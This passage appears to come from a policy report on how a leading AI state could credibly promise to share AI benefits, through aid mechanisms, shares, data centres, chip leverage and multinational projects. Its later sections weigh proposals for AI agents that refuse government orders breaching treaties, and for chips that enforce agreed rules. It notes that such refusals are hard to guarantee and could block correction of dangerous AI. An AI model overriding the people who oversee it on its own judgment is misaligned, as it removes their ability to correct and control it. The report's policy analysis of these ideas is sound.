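A leading state could promise to buy, say, a good tutoring system in Hausa for Nigerian schools. A company that had built one would then lobby its own government to honour the promise, which would help if a less generous president took office. This would help less with the power shift problem, because a company earning enormous profits elsewhere might not bother to build the system, and Nigeria would have no claim on those profits.

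### Conditional compliance under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India did not join at first, because substitutes were expensive. In 1990 members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and both countries joined soon afterwards.

Under the amended treaty, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" that rich countries owe. A developing country that cannot comply because the money has not arrived can notify the treaty's secretariat. The members then have to consider what to do, and nobody can begin non-compliance proceedings against that country until they meet.

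Rich countries initially agreed to give the fund up to $240 million for 1991 to 1993, and its budget grew to $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Over the fund's first three decades, they paid more than 90% of what they pledged. Much of the shortfall came from Russia and other former Soviet states. The United States, the largest donor, contributed under presidents of both parties even though Congress voted on the money each year.

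The link between payment and compliance probably helped, but paying was also in the donors' interest. If China had kept using the chemicals, Americans and Europeans would have faced more skin cancer. Western companies had substitutes to sell, and the sums were small.

Countries that agreed to enforce AI safety rules or export controls could comply only as long as they were paid. A new American government would then have to weigh the money saved by not paying against the loss of their cooperation. But the threat to stop complying would work only while the United States still needed their help, and a country that stopped enforcing safety rules might endanger itself too.

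### Trading in small steps

Two sides can reduce the risk of a large exchange by dividing it into smaller ones. For example, other countries could close a tenth of their AI programmes at a time, with the leader paying after each closure. If the leader stops paying, the other countries have closed only one tenth without payment, and the leader loses the remaining closures.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt part of its AI work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. North Korea kept this option in 1994, when it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. It agreed to dismantle the old facilities only as the new reactors neared completion. The oil often came late, and the reactor project fell years behind. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching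 uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea restarted its plutonium reactor within months. Its ability to restart protected it against American default but left the United States with little lasting benefit from the freeze.

An AI programme would be harder to restart than a reactor. After a two-year pause, its chips would be out of date, its engineers might have left, and the leader would have moved further ahead, so a halt that is reversible in principle can quickly become permanent.

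Small steps protect well against an election, because a new government can default on only one step at a time. They also suit a gradual power shift, since each side can reconsider before the balance has changed much. They fail if the leading state makes a sudden leap between steps. The last step is also difficult, because the recipients have nothing left to withhold after it. It should therefore be small, or the exchange should have no fixed end.

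### Arbitration and immunity

International contracts often let arbitrators decide whether one side has defaulted. The OPEC Fund's *General Conditions for Public Sector Loans* (2025), for example, send a dispute with a borrowing government to binding arbitration if the two sides cannot settle it within 90 days.

Collecting the money can be much harder than winning the case. A state normally has immunity in foreign courts, and may need to give it up once to let the other side bring a case and again to let the other side seize its property. Even then, embassies, warships and central bank reserves usually have special protection. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, who were still trying to collect more than a decade later.

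Investors who had refused to accept losses on Argentina's debt did better. Argentina had agreed to let American courts hear their claims, and a judge in New York stopped it from paying its other bondholders until it paid these investors. In 2016, after a change of president, Argentina paid the four largest holdouts about $4.65 billion. The investors succeeded because Argentina's payments went through New York. A country trying to collect from the United States would need similar control over something the United States valued, such as a deposit abroad.

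American courts might be more useful than foreign ones. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that health insurers could sue the United States for about $12 billion that a 2010 law had promised them, even though Congress had refused to provide the money. The government could pay such judgments from a permanent fund without another vote. Congress could pass a law giving other countries an equally clear right to AI payments and allowing them to sue for the money. A later Congress that disliked the payments would then have to repeal the law instead of leaving them out of the budget. Repeal would be difficult for a divided Congress, but not for one determined to keep the money.

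## Handing over assets and votes in advance

If Congress wanted to stop paying other countries, it could repeal even a law that let them sue for the money. It would have more trouble taking back something they already had. Once a country owns an asset, its only worry is whether the leading state can take it back or make it useless.

The leader then has to trust the recipient. A country that received a powerful model in return for closing its own AI programme could keep the model and quietly reopen the programme.

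### Buying shares in AI companies

In the earlier example, the leader promised other countries 5% of its AI income every year. If those countries owned 5% of the leader's AI companies, they would have a claim on a similar sum without the leader's government having to approve it.

Foreign states can now buy such shares on the stock market. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic's offering in November was even larger (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). Europeans could also take part (Dina, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was already one of Anthropic's largest investors and plans to stay invested (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026). Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes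 in the main American technology companies.

A country that buys shares at the market price is making an investment, not being given a share of the benefits. At the offer price, 0.1% of Anthropic cost about $1.5 billion, or more than 1% of Kenya's yearly national income. If investors already expect enormous profits, the price reflects that, and a buyer does unusually well only if the company beats those expectations. The shares can still be useful insurance, since they would probably rise in value if AI replaced many of the country's workers.

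Foreign buyers also get very little control. Anthropic's seven founders own a company that has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and all the ordinary shares together have the other 49.9% (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That vote elects three of the seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other four. Even if foreign governments bought every ordinary share, they could not elect a director on their own.

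### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies build AGI under their host government's rules and sell shares to people and governments everywhere. Even rival states could buy in, with each country perhaps limited to 20% of a company. Companies could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

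The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom would like these promises written into laws and treaties, but thinks informal pledges would be better than nothing.

Bostrom mainly argues that courts and companies have long experience protecting shareholders, while a new international body would have none. Wide ownership would also give rich and powerful people in many countries a selfish reason to resist confiscation. He compares this to multinational companies that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts.

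The obvious weakness of open investment is that poor people own very few shares. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if the United States nationalised AGI and divided it equally among Americans. Open investment is less unequal on this measure, but a Kenyan farmer without savings would own nothing in either case. Bostrom calls the model basically the status quo, and says he proposed it as an option to compare with others rather than out of strong conviction.

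### What a government can do to foreign shareholders

Suppose other countries own 5% of AI companies that earn 1,000 a year before tax. With a 21% tax on profits, their share of after-tax profits is 39.5. If the United States raised the tax to 70%, that would fall to 15, even though they still owned 5% of the companies.

If the US imposed a high tax on AI profits, American shareholders would lose as much per share as foreign ones, and would lobby against the tax. Recipients of foreign aid have no such allies. But Americans, unlike foreigners, would get some of the money back through public spending. Bostrom also notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares, so most voters might gain from the tax.

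A tax on foreign shareholders alone would meet less resistance. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise taxes on investors from countries whose own taxes it considered unfair to American companies. The bill would also have ended a tax exemption for those countries' state funds. Congress dropped both measures that summer after a concession from other G7 governments, which agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax.

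Dilution, in which a company issues new shares, is less worrying. If the company sells them at the market price, existing owners hold a smaller part of a company with more cash, so they lose voting power but not money. They lose money if insiders get the shares below the market price. For example, if a company with 100 shares sells 10 more at half price, each old share loses about 4.5% of its value. That also hurts American owners, who can sue.

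If the United States nationalised an AI company, its constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, including to owners from friendly countries. A court would probably base the amount on the market price, so the owners could lose any windfall that investors had not foreseen.

Owners from hostile countries are in a much weaker position. The United States seized German-owned businesses during the First World War and auctioned off the American branch of the drug company Bayer in 1918. In peacetime, a government committee that reviews foreign investments can block a purchase, restrict a foreign owner's votes or force a sale. In 2019 it made a Chinese company agree to sell the dating app Grindr. Shares are therefore a better guarantee for Norway or Singapore than for China, whose fears Bostrom particularly hopes to calm.

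Cancelling foreigners' shares would do great financial harm to the United States. Foreigners own more than $30 trillion of American shares and bonds, and many would sell if they thought theirs might be cancelled next. This is a much bigger deterrent than most aid recipients have. The deterrent would weaken if AI made the United States so rich that it no longer needed foreign money.

### Shares for countries that cannot afford them

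Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would own shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would have the most money when AI companies were doing best, which is probably also when AI was disrupting the most jobs.

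Suppose the United States bought $250 billion of AI shares and gave them to a fund for the poorest countries. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, it would start by paying $10 billion a year. If the shares rose tenfold, the annual payments would rise to $100 billion without another vote in Congress. The fund might have to sell some shares to make these payments, because fast-growing companies often pay no dividends.

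Acquiring the shares is the difficult first step, because buying them would cost more than eight times what the United States spent on all foreign aid in 2025. Companies could give the shares instead, as Anthropic has done for its own charitable fund, but a gift to a charity does not make any country an owner. A poor country would be safer if the shares belonged to a fund that it helped to run. It would also want the right to sell them, so that its health budget did not depend on one industry.

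This kind of gift poses little security risk to the leader because a shareholder receives money but no access to the technology. However, a rival could spend the money on its own AI programme.

### Data centres on the recipient's soil

A country might prefer to have the computers on its own soil. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggests that countries such as Britain and Japan host secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. It argues that the companies would benefit too, because they could better resist pressure from the American government. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a very large data centre of this kind in Abu Dhabi.

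Having the building does not mean controlling what runs inside it.

| Part of the data centre | Who controls it | What could happen in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | The host country | It can cut the power or seize the machines |
| Chips | Their owner, within the terms of the US export licence | They keep running, but the US can refuse replacements |
| Model weights | The AI company | The company can delete or lock them from abroad |
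| Updates and new models | The AI company and its government | They stop arriving |

The AI company can store its model in encrypted form and send the key from its own servers each time a machine starts. If the company stops sending the key, the host has working chips but cannot read the model file. The host could still use the chips to run a different model that anyone may download, and this fallback may be the most valuable part of the arrangement for the host.

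American licences can limit who uses the chips, how the operator guards them and whether it can resell them. The terms can also change after a company has built its plant. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their chip factories in China, and later gave them approval one year at a time. Those factories were in a rival country, but any data centre that needs new American chips every few years is also vulnerable to changes in licence terms.

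Placing chips in another country is riskier for the leader than giving it shares. The host could seize the chips or let a third country use them, and model weights might be easier to steal there than from a data center in the United States. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could check what kind of work customers are doing, so that nobody uses shared computers to train a dangerous model. This would make the leader more willing to share, but it would also mean that an American company monitors the recipient's computers.

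### Model weights that anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest form of access for an AI company to take back, because the company gives up control of every copy. It can delete its own file and change the licence for later versions, but a ministry that has saved the weights on its own machines can keep using them offline.

The ministry still needs chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need at least 13 of them to hold one copy. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost almost $400,000, not counting servers, cooling or electricity. Serving a whole country would take many more. The ministry could rent chips instead, but then the cloud company could cut off its access.

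The model will also fall behind newer ones. This matters little for some uses, since a model that teaches arithmetic well in 2026 will still do so in 2030, but it matters a great deal for a bank whose attackers use newer models to find flaws in its software. A country that wants to stay close to the frontier needs further releases, and a promise to keep releasing models can be revoked like any other.

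A company's attitude can change quickly, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, showed over releasing model weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long argument for releasing them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", but everyone who had downloaded its earlier models could go on using them.

### Votes in a joint project

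A country could also ask for a say in how AI is built and shared. The closest precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Members put in capital in proportion to their expected use of the network. In return they got satellite service, a share of the earnings, votes, and free access to the technology.

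The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). New members could have no more than 17% between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then go ahead without Europe.

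These terms were temporary, and the United States had agreed to negotiate permanent ones. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40%. The American company that had managed the network also gave up that role by the end of the decade.

The United States accepted this loss of influence partly because it wanted a quick success in space to counter the Soviet Union's, and it needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations. It also got the satellite system it preferred while it was still in charge. Poorer countries had no part in the first negotiations, but many joined later. Intelsat had to charge all members the same prices, so when competition lowered prices in rich countries, poorer countries paid less too. Rich countries lost interest once they had other networks and the Cold War was over, and Intelsat became a private company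 in 2001.

Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the other members could accept a promise of better terms later, when they would be in a stronger position. Many people expect the American lead in AI to grow. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. A country joining an AI project would therefore need its votes in the founding agreement, because it would have less to bargain with by the time a promised renegotiation came due.

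Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project based on Intelsat. A small group of democracies would found it, and the United States would have 52% of the votes. Since 52% wins any ordinary vote, the other members' influence would depend on which decisions needed a larger majority. If cutting off a member's access took two-thirds of the votes, for example, the United States would have to persuade members holding another 15% or so of the votes. Bostrom suggests that this kind of project might also make it easier to exempt foreign partners' share of the profits from American tax.

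In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from large training runs. MAGIC would begin with scientific work such as finding new medicines. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether governments would agree to such a ban.

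A more modest proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative, is for a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. One model is the nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan, where the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply has failed for political reasons. An AI version could keep chips and model weights for countries that lost access to their supplier, but it would have to replace them far more often than uranium.

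### Who physically holds the system?

A member's vote is worth less if another member has the machines. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in Quebec that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone without the other's consent. British scientists joined the American project, but the factories and the bombs were in the United States. In 1946 Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, and most of its members had never heard of the agreement. Britain gave up its veto in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952.

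If an AI project had its only data centre in Texas, its members would be in much the same position as Britain. Hausenloy and colleagues would host their project in a neutral country, and suggest Singapore. That would make it harder for the United States to take over the system, but Singapore would have to withstand pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

Members could instead keep working copies of the model in several countries. Each of those countries could then still use it if the United States withdrew, but thieves would have more places to steal it from. Members could also divide the weights so that no country had a complete set. That would stop any member from running the model alone, but it would not protect the others against a country that ran the data centre where the pieces were combined.

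Bostrom first questions whether today's powerful governments and funders would support a worldwide project. He adds that secrets would be hard to keep with staff from nearly 200 countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that including more countries may make the project less secure. They suggest letting many countries take part in the ban and share the benefits, but limiting the most sensitive research to a few. The countries left out of that research would have to rely on what the others told them about the system's capabilities.

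### The danger of gifts that nobody can recall

There is a strong case against permanently handing over powerful AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that doing so could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that more competitors at the frontier might mean less careful testing. They think the harm could outweigh the benefits. It could also be worst in poorer countries, which have less money to prepare for an attack or recover from one.

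Suppose a model would bring its recipients benefits worth 50 a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that after the first year people learn to use it for attacks that cost the world 1,000 a year. If the recipients have the weights, the attacks can continue for nine years, so the expected damage is 450, which leaves only 50 of the 500 in benefits. If they have access over the internet instead, the leader can switch the model off as soon as the danger becomes clear, which leaves about 478.

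The comparison changes if the leader might also switch off internet access for political reasons. At a 5% chance of disaster, a copy of the weights is no better than internet access that is certain to end after one year. But at a 1% chance, the copy is worth 410, which is more than internet access is worth if the chance of a political cut-off after the first year exceeds about 19%. The right choice depends on how dangerous the model is and how much the recipient trusts the leader, and the two governments are likely to disagree about both.

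*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests reducing the danger by sharing narrow models, such as those built for health care, or general models one to three generations old. If the leader kept its best systems private, the shared models might still be better than anything on the market.

A narrow model isn't always safe. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected their drug-design AI system to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A model that schedules hospital appointments or predicts crop yields would be much safer to hand over.

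Older models are also safer to share because, by the time the leader shares one, other developers may have released models with similar abilities, so it adds little to what criminals can already do. But it may add little to what the recipient can already do, too. Waiting to share a model is most useful when defenders need time, for example to repair the software flaws it can find.

A gift of AI is more believable if the leader cannot take it back, but that also makes it more dangerous to give. Giving older and narrower models eases this conflict, but only for some recipients. A clinic in Nairobi might reasonably choose a two-year-old medical model that it can keep over a newer one that the United States can switch off. But Kenya's cyber defence agency may need the newest model, which the United States has the most reason to keep under its control.

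## Keeping leverage, and building the promise into AI systems

A country that needs the newest models depends on the leading state to keep sharing them, even after ordinary penalties no longer matter to that state. Other countries might still influence the leading state if they controlled something essential to its AI industry. Alternatively, the AI systems might refuse to help the state break its promise.

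### What chipmaking countries could withhold

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips in California but depends on several other countries to make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture Nvidia's chips. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that goes with the chips, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print the circuits. No state has a complete supply chain of its own for the best AI chips, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *Part III* of a study of AI chips.

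This kind of leverage could grow with the leader's income. If a chip embargo would always cost the leader 10% of its AI income, the leader would have a reason to keep paying the 5% it owed in the earlier example, however rich it became.

China showed in 2025 that a supplier can put pressure on the United States. In April it began requiring licences for exports of several rare earth metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. In July the United States lifted its recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal to resume shipments of the metals.

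In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson proposes that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea use their leverage while they still have it. They would keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment, buy its AI, and support it diplomatically and militarily. In return, their companies would get AI on the same terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

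Davidson thinks access alone might keep these economies strong. Companies need factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to make money from AI, and most of those are outside the United States. If several AI companies sold similar models, competition would also hold down prices.

### The threat to turn to China

The United States needs its allies' help partly because it can't be sure of beating China. Davidson argues that the allies should therefore be willing to sell chips and equipment to China if the United States denies them access to AI. Without that alternative, they could only ask for access and hope to get it. He concedes that few politicians would consider this today.

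The threat is least believable from some of the countries with the most to withhold. Taiwan makes the chips, but it needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection. The Netherlands faces less danger from China, but ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so the United States could also stop production. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from delivering any EUV machine to China.

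A country that switched to China would still depend on a leading state's promise. China has drafted export controls of its own, and it would have less reason to be generous once the country had broken with the United States.

Most poor countries have nothing comparable to withhold. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled in the months after the country suspended exports in February 2025. But cobalt goes mainly into batteries, which manufacturers can make without it. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that many middle-income states could get stuck in lower-value roles such as hosting data centres. Hosting brings some influence if a country has a lot to offer. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) credits the United Arab Emirates' money, energy and location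 with making it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but a country such as Kenya can't offer $100 billion of investment.

The Netherlands could demand access for Kenya as part of its own deal. But ASML is the most valuable Dutch company, and few Dutch voters would want to stop its exports because a payment to Kenya was late. The Netherlands could easily give up Kenya's access in the final round of negotiations. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers buy AI together. Poor countries might do slightly better by doing the same, because a joint contract would be worth more to an AI company.

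### How long the leverage would last

In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. The restrictions helped to weaken Japan's leverage, because South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals themselves. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, South Korea was buying much less hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, from Japan than before.

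EUV machines are far harder to replace, since ASML took about two decades to develop them. But the leader might have powerful AI to help design its own. It is also already bringing some chip production home. TSMC has said it will invest $165 billion in Arizona, where it has begun making Nvidia chips. If new American factories reduced the cost of an embargo from 10% of the leader's AI income to 4%, the leader would have no material reason to keep paying its 5%.

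An embargo also works slowly, because chips already in American data centres keep running. It might do serious damage over three years and almost none over three months. If AI began to improve very quickly, the United States could pull far ahead before it ran short of chips.

### Agreeing on a way to disable data centres

Davidson proposes a safeguard against the United States suddenly changing its mind, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and its allies would agree in advance on a way for the allies to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to AI. They could also put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. He expects governments to consider this only late, once they understand the stakes.

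Aarne and Petrie describe a version that would leave the machines intact. AI chips would need an operating licence, which would let each group of participating states disable much of the others' computing power. They don't expect states to do this regularly. The option would mainly help weaker states negotiate for slower development or shared technology.

The United States would have to accept any such arrangement while it still needed its allies, and leave it in place afterwards. Allies that disabled a data centre would also be destroying something they used themselves. Britain might threaten to do this if it lost all access to AI, but would be unlikely to do so over a new model arriving three months late. For a small breach, a threat to withhold the chips' licence for a week would be more believable, since the United States could restart the chips once it had put things right.

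Threats of this kind could start a war. Davidson lists a higher risk of war among the drawbacks of strengthening middle powers. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that, in a race to superintelligence, states falling permanently behind would attack the leader's AI programme before it is too late. A country that is losing its leverage has a similar reason to use it early, and the leader has a reason to remove the threat first. A reversible measure with rules both sides know is therefore much safer than a hint that an ally might attack.

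### A frontier model built by allies

Countries with some leverage could use it to become suppliers themselves. After the American order of June 2026, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that it might cost a coalition of democracies roughly $500 billion over four years to build a model as good as the best American ones. He claims only that his figures should be of the right order of magnitude.

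| Expense | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Cheaper electricity, dividends and other payments to keep voters and industry on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers from American companies | $65 billion |
| Teams and technology from existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
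| Energy and improvements to power grids | $13 billion |
| American AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

The chips cost so much partly because the allies have few of their own. In October 2025 the United States had about 14 times as much AI computing power as the other six G7 members combined, according to figures in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025).

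The project would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, and the United States could block the sale. If it did, Leicht suggests, the coalition should withhold EUV machines and other supplies that Nvidia needs, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby its own government to allow the exports. Allowing them would be a smaller concession for the United States than sharing its best models. But the tactic would use up leverage that could otherwise help the allies get access to American AI.

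The coalition would have a commitment problem of its own. Leicht names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they want American security guarantees. The United States could also tempt any member to leave by offering it data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht therefore wants members to hand over most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a way they could not undo by leaving.

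He thinks the project would probably succeed only at full scale, and that it probably won't happen. Cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a speculative technology that many voters dislike. A cheaper project would produce a model some months behind the best, which would help little if the United States restricted the best models because they were so important. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls the essay the best thing written on the subject, but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

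Under Leicht's plan, countries outside the coalition could pay for guaranteed access, one tier below members' access. Kenya would gain a third supplier, which would help it bargain with the other two, but it would still be relying on a promise from much stronger governments.

### Writing the promise into the AI

The leading state may eventually do much of its governing, research and fighting through AI systems. If those systems refused to help it break a promise, the promise would be harder to break.

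The simplest version uses a model specification, a developer's document describing how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a clause on respecting other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. Developers would train their models to follow it. The clause would have some value even if officials could bypass it, because removing it would serve as a warning, especially if the government had to announce the change.

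*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. Suppose an official tells such an agent at the US Treasury to cancel a treaty payment. The agent would find the relevant articles, consider the possible readings, and check any rulings by the treaty's arbitrators. If it judged the risk of a breach too high, it would refuse. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope this could make commitments to share AI's benefits "nearly irrevocable".

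AI is already good at some of the legal work. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which AI-written arguments scored average to superior in the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest for law students. They also cite tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which models correctly described how to identify a rule of customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. A country that disagreed with an agent's decision might therefore learn little from the reasons the agent gave. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that an AI system can really reflect on whether an action is legal.

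The promise could also go into the hardware. In Aarne and Petrie's design, each AI chip has an extra processor that can report how the chip is used and block forbidden uses. The chips would accept new rules only if all, or a large majority, of the participating states had signed them electronically. A state that wanted to leave would have to build new chips without the processor, which would give the others time to react. A non-leading state with one of the required signatures would have some say over the rules, even without a chip industry.

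### Why such guarantees are hard to trust

Patell and Guest, who study promises not to attack, doubt that anyone can yet make an AI system refuse reliably. Users often get models to do things the developers tried to prevent. A government with the model weights could also cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. Other countries would need to know that the model in use was still the one they had checked.

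They would also have to be sure that the leader had no other powerful system. Patell and Guest say this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States to rule out secret data centres. A secret system would be just as damaging to a promise to share, because the known system could pay out the promised 5% of its earnings while the secret one earned ten times as much without sharing any of it.

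Successor models create another problem, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to help build a successor unless the successor makes the same promise. If every generation had a 95% chance of passing the promise on intact, the promise would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. The same technique could equally lock in a bad rule. A promise that nobody can remove could also make accidents worse, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be dangerous.

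The hardware has weaknesses too. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if a factory secretly altered 1,000 chips, testing one in every thousand of its chips would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered chip. They also propose other checks, such as giving each chip two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the chips as long as the blocs did not collude. That may be enough for arms control, but the United States and China would both have a reason to collude against a promise to share with other countries, because they would save money if it failed.

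Davidson raises the more basic objection that a promise would bind the United States completely only if the country could not break it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres. That would require handing political and military power to AI permanently. Other countries would have to judge whether people could ever take that power back, which Davidson compares to predicting who would win a civil war. He expects any such transfer to be gradual, with no clear point at which it became irreversible.

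### Why a duty to share is harder to build in than a ban

An AI system can obey the rule "do not attack" by refusing to help with an attack. But if Congress breaks a promise to share by not funding a payment, there may be no order for the system to refuse. To keep the promise, the system would need the authority to move public money without Congress's approval, or to give foreigners a model against its own government's wishes.

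An AI system built to keep the promise would also need a precise account of what the leader owed. People may disagree about whether a cyberattack violates a country's sovereignty, but they usually recognise an invasion, whereas "five per cent of AI income" is harder to define. For example, AI might design a drug that earns money for 20 years, long after the company has stopped using that AI. Once AI plays a part in almost every business, the phrase might cover most of the economy or very little of it, depending on the accounting. A permanent rule would need someone with the power to update it, and the leader might then use that power to reduce what it owed.

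The leader would probably also lose less from a ban than from a promise to pay 50 a year. In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States doesn't much want to conquer other countries, so it would lose little by giving up the ability to do so.

Sharing access to a model suits this approach better than sharing money does. Aarne and Petrie describe putting a model on the recipient's own chips, where the recipient could use it privately and the leader could not take it back. The hardware would stop the recipient from copying the weights or removing the safeguards, which would make an irrevocable gift considerably less dangerous. Making chips enforce the sharing itself would be harder. Chips could block a new model from running until other countries had received it, but that would probably require a third party that everyone trusted to hold the model.

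Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer promising not to threaten others, because this would let them keep their technological lead. Lagging states may do better to press early for shared access or a veto.

A weaker safeguard could still help protect promised payments. Suppose Congress had approved ten years of payments, and an AI agent made each one on time unless it received a public order to stop. The government could still default, but not by losing the paperwork or quietly delaying a transfer. The United States would give up far less control than it would with an agent it could not overrule.

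### The case for preventing superintelligence

Some people doubt that any of these guarantees would hold against a state with superintelligence, and would rather nobody built it. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls the alternative the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins the race to superintelligence. For this to work, the superpower must also keep control of the superintelligence and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the weaker country would have "absolutely no recourse" if the superpower mistreated it.

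Suppose a country thinks its patron has a 60% chance of winning, an 80% chance of keeping control and a 90% chance of avoiding war. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that a victorious patron would respect its independence, its bet on the patron has only about a 22% chance of succeeding.

These numbers are invented, and the wager looks better if no state can gain such complete dominance. The Emirates' deal with the United States suggests that a smaller country can get good terms while its partner still needs it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the pessimists' fear that international relations could change from anarchy, with no authority above states, to a hierarchy with the winner at the top.

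Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a milder proposal, in which the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown" that could spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade.

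A ban would itself be a promise between the two leading states, and each would want proof that the other had no secret programme. One advantage over a promise to share is that each could respond to cheating by restarting its own work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest under some conditions, but finds little scope for one at present.

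A ban on superintelligence would help keep ordinary penalties effective by preventing a sudden leap in the leader's power. It would not secure the payments by itself, because AI well short of superintelligence might make the leader rich enough to gain by defaulting. The United States could still cut off access to the models that remained legal.

A poor country that supported a ban on superintelligence would give up its share of any benefits the technology might have brought, such as new medicines. The less it expected the leading state to share those benefits, the less it would lose by supporting the ban. A leading state that wants other countries to accept its AI programme therefore has a selfish reason to make its promises to share believable.
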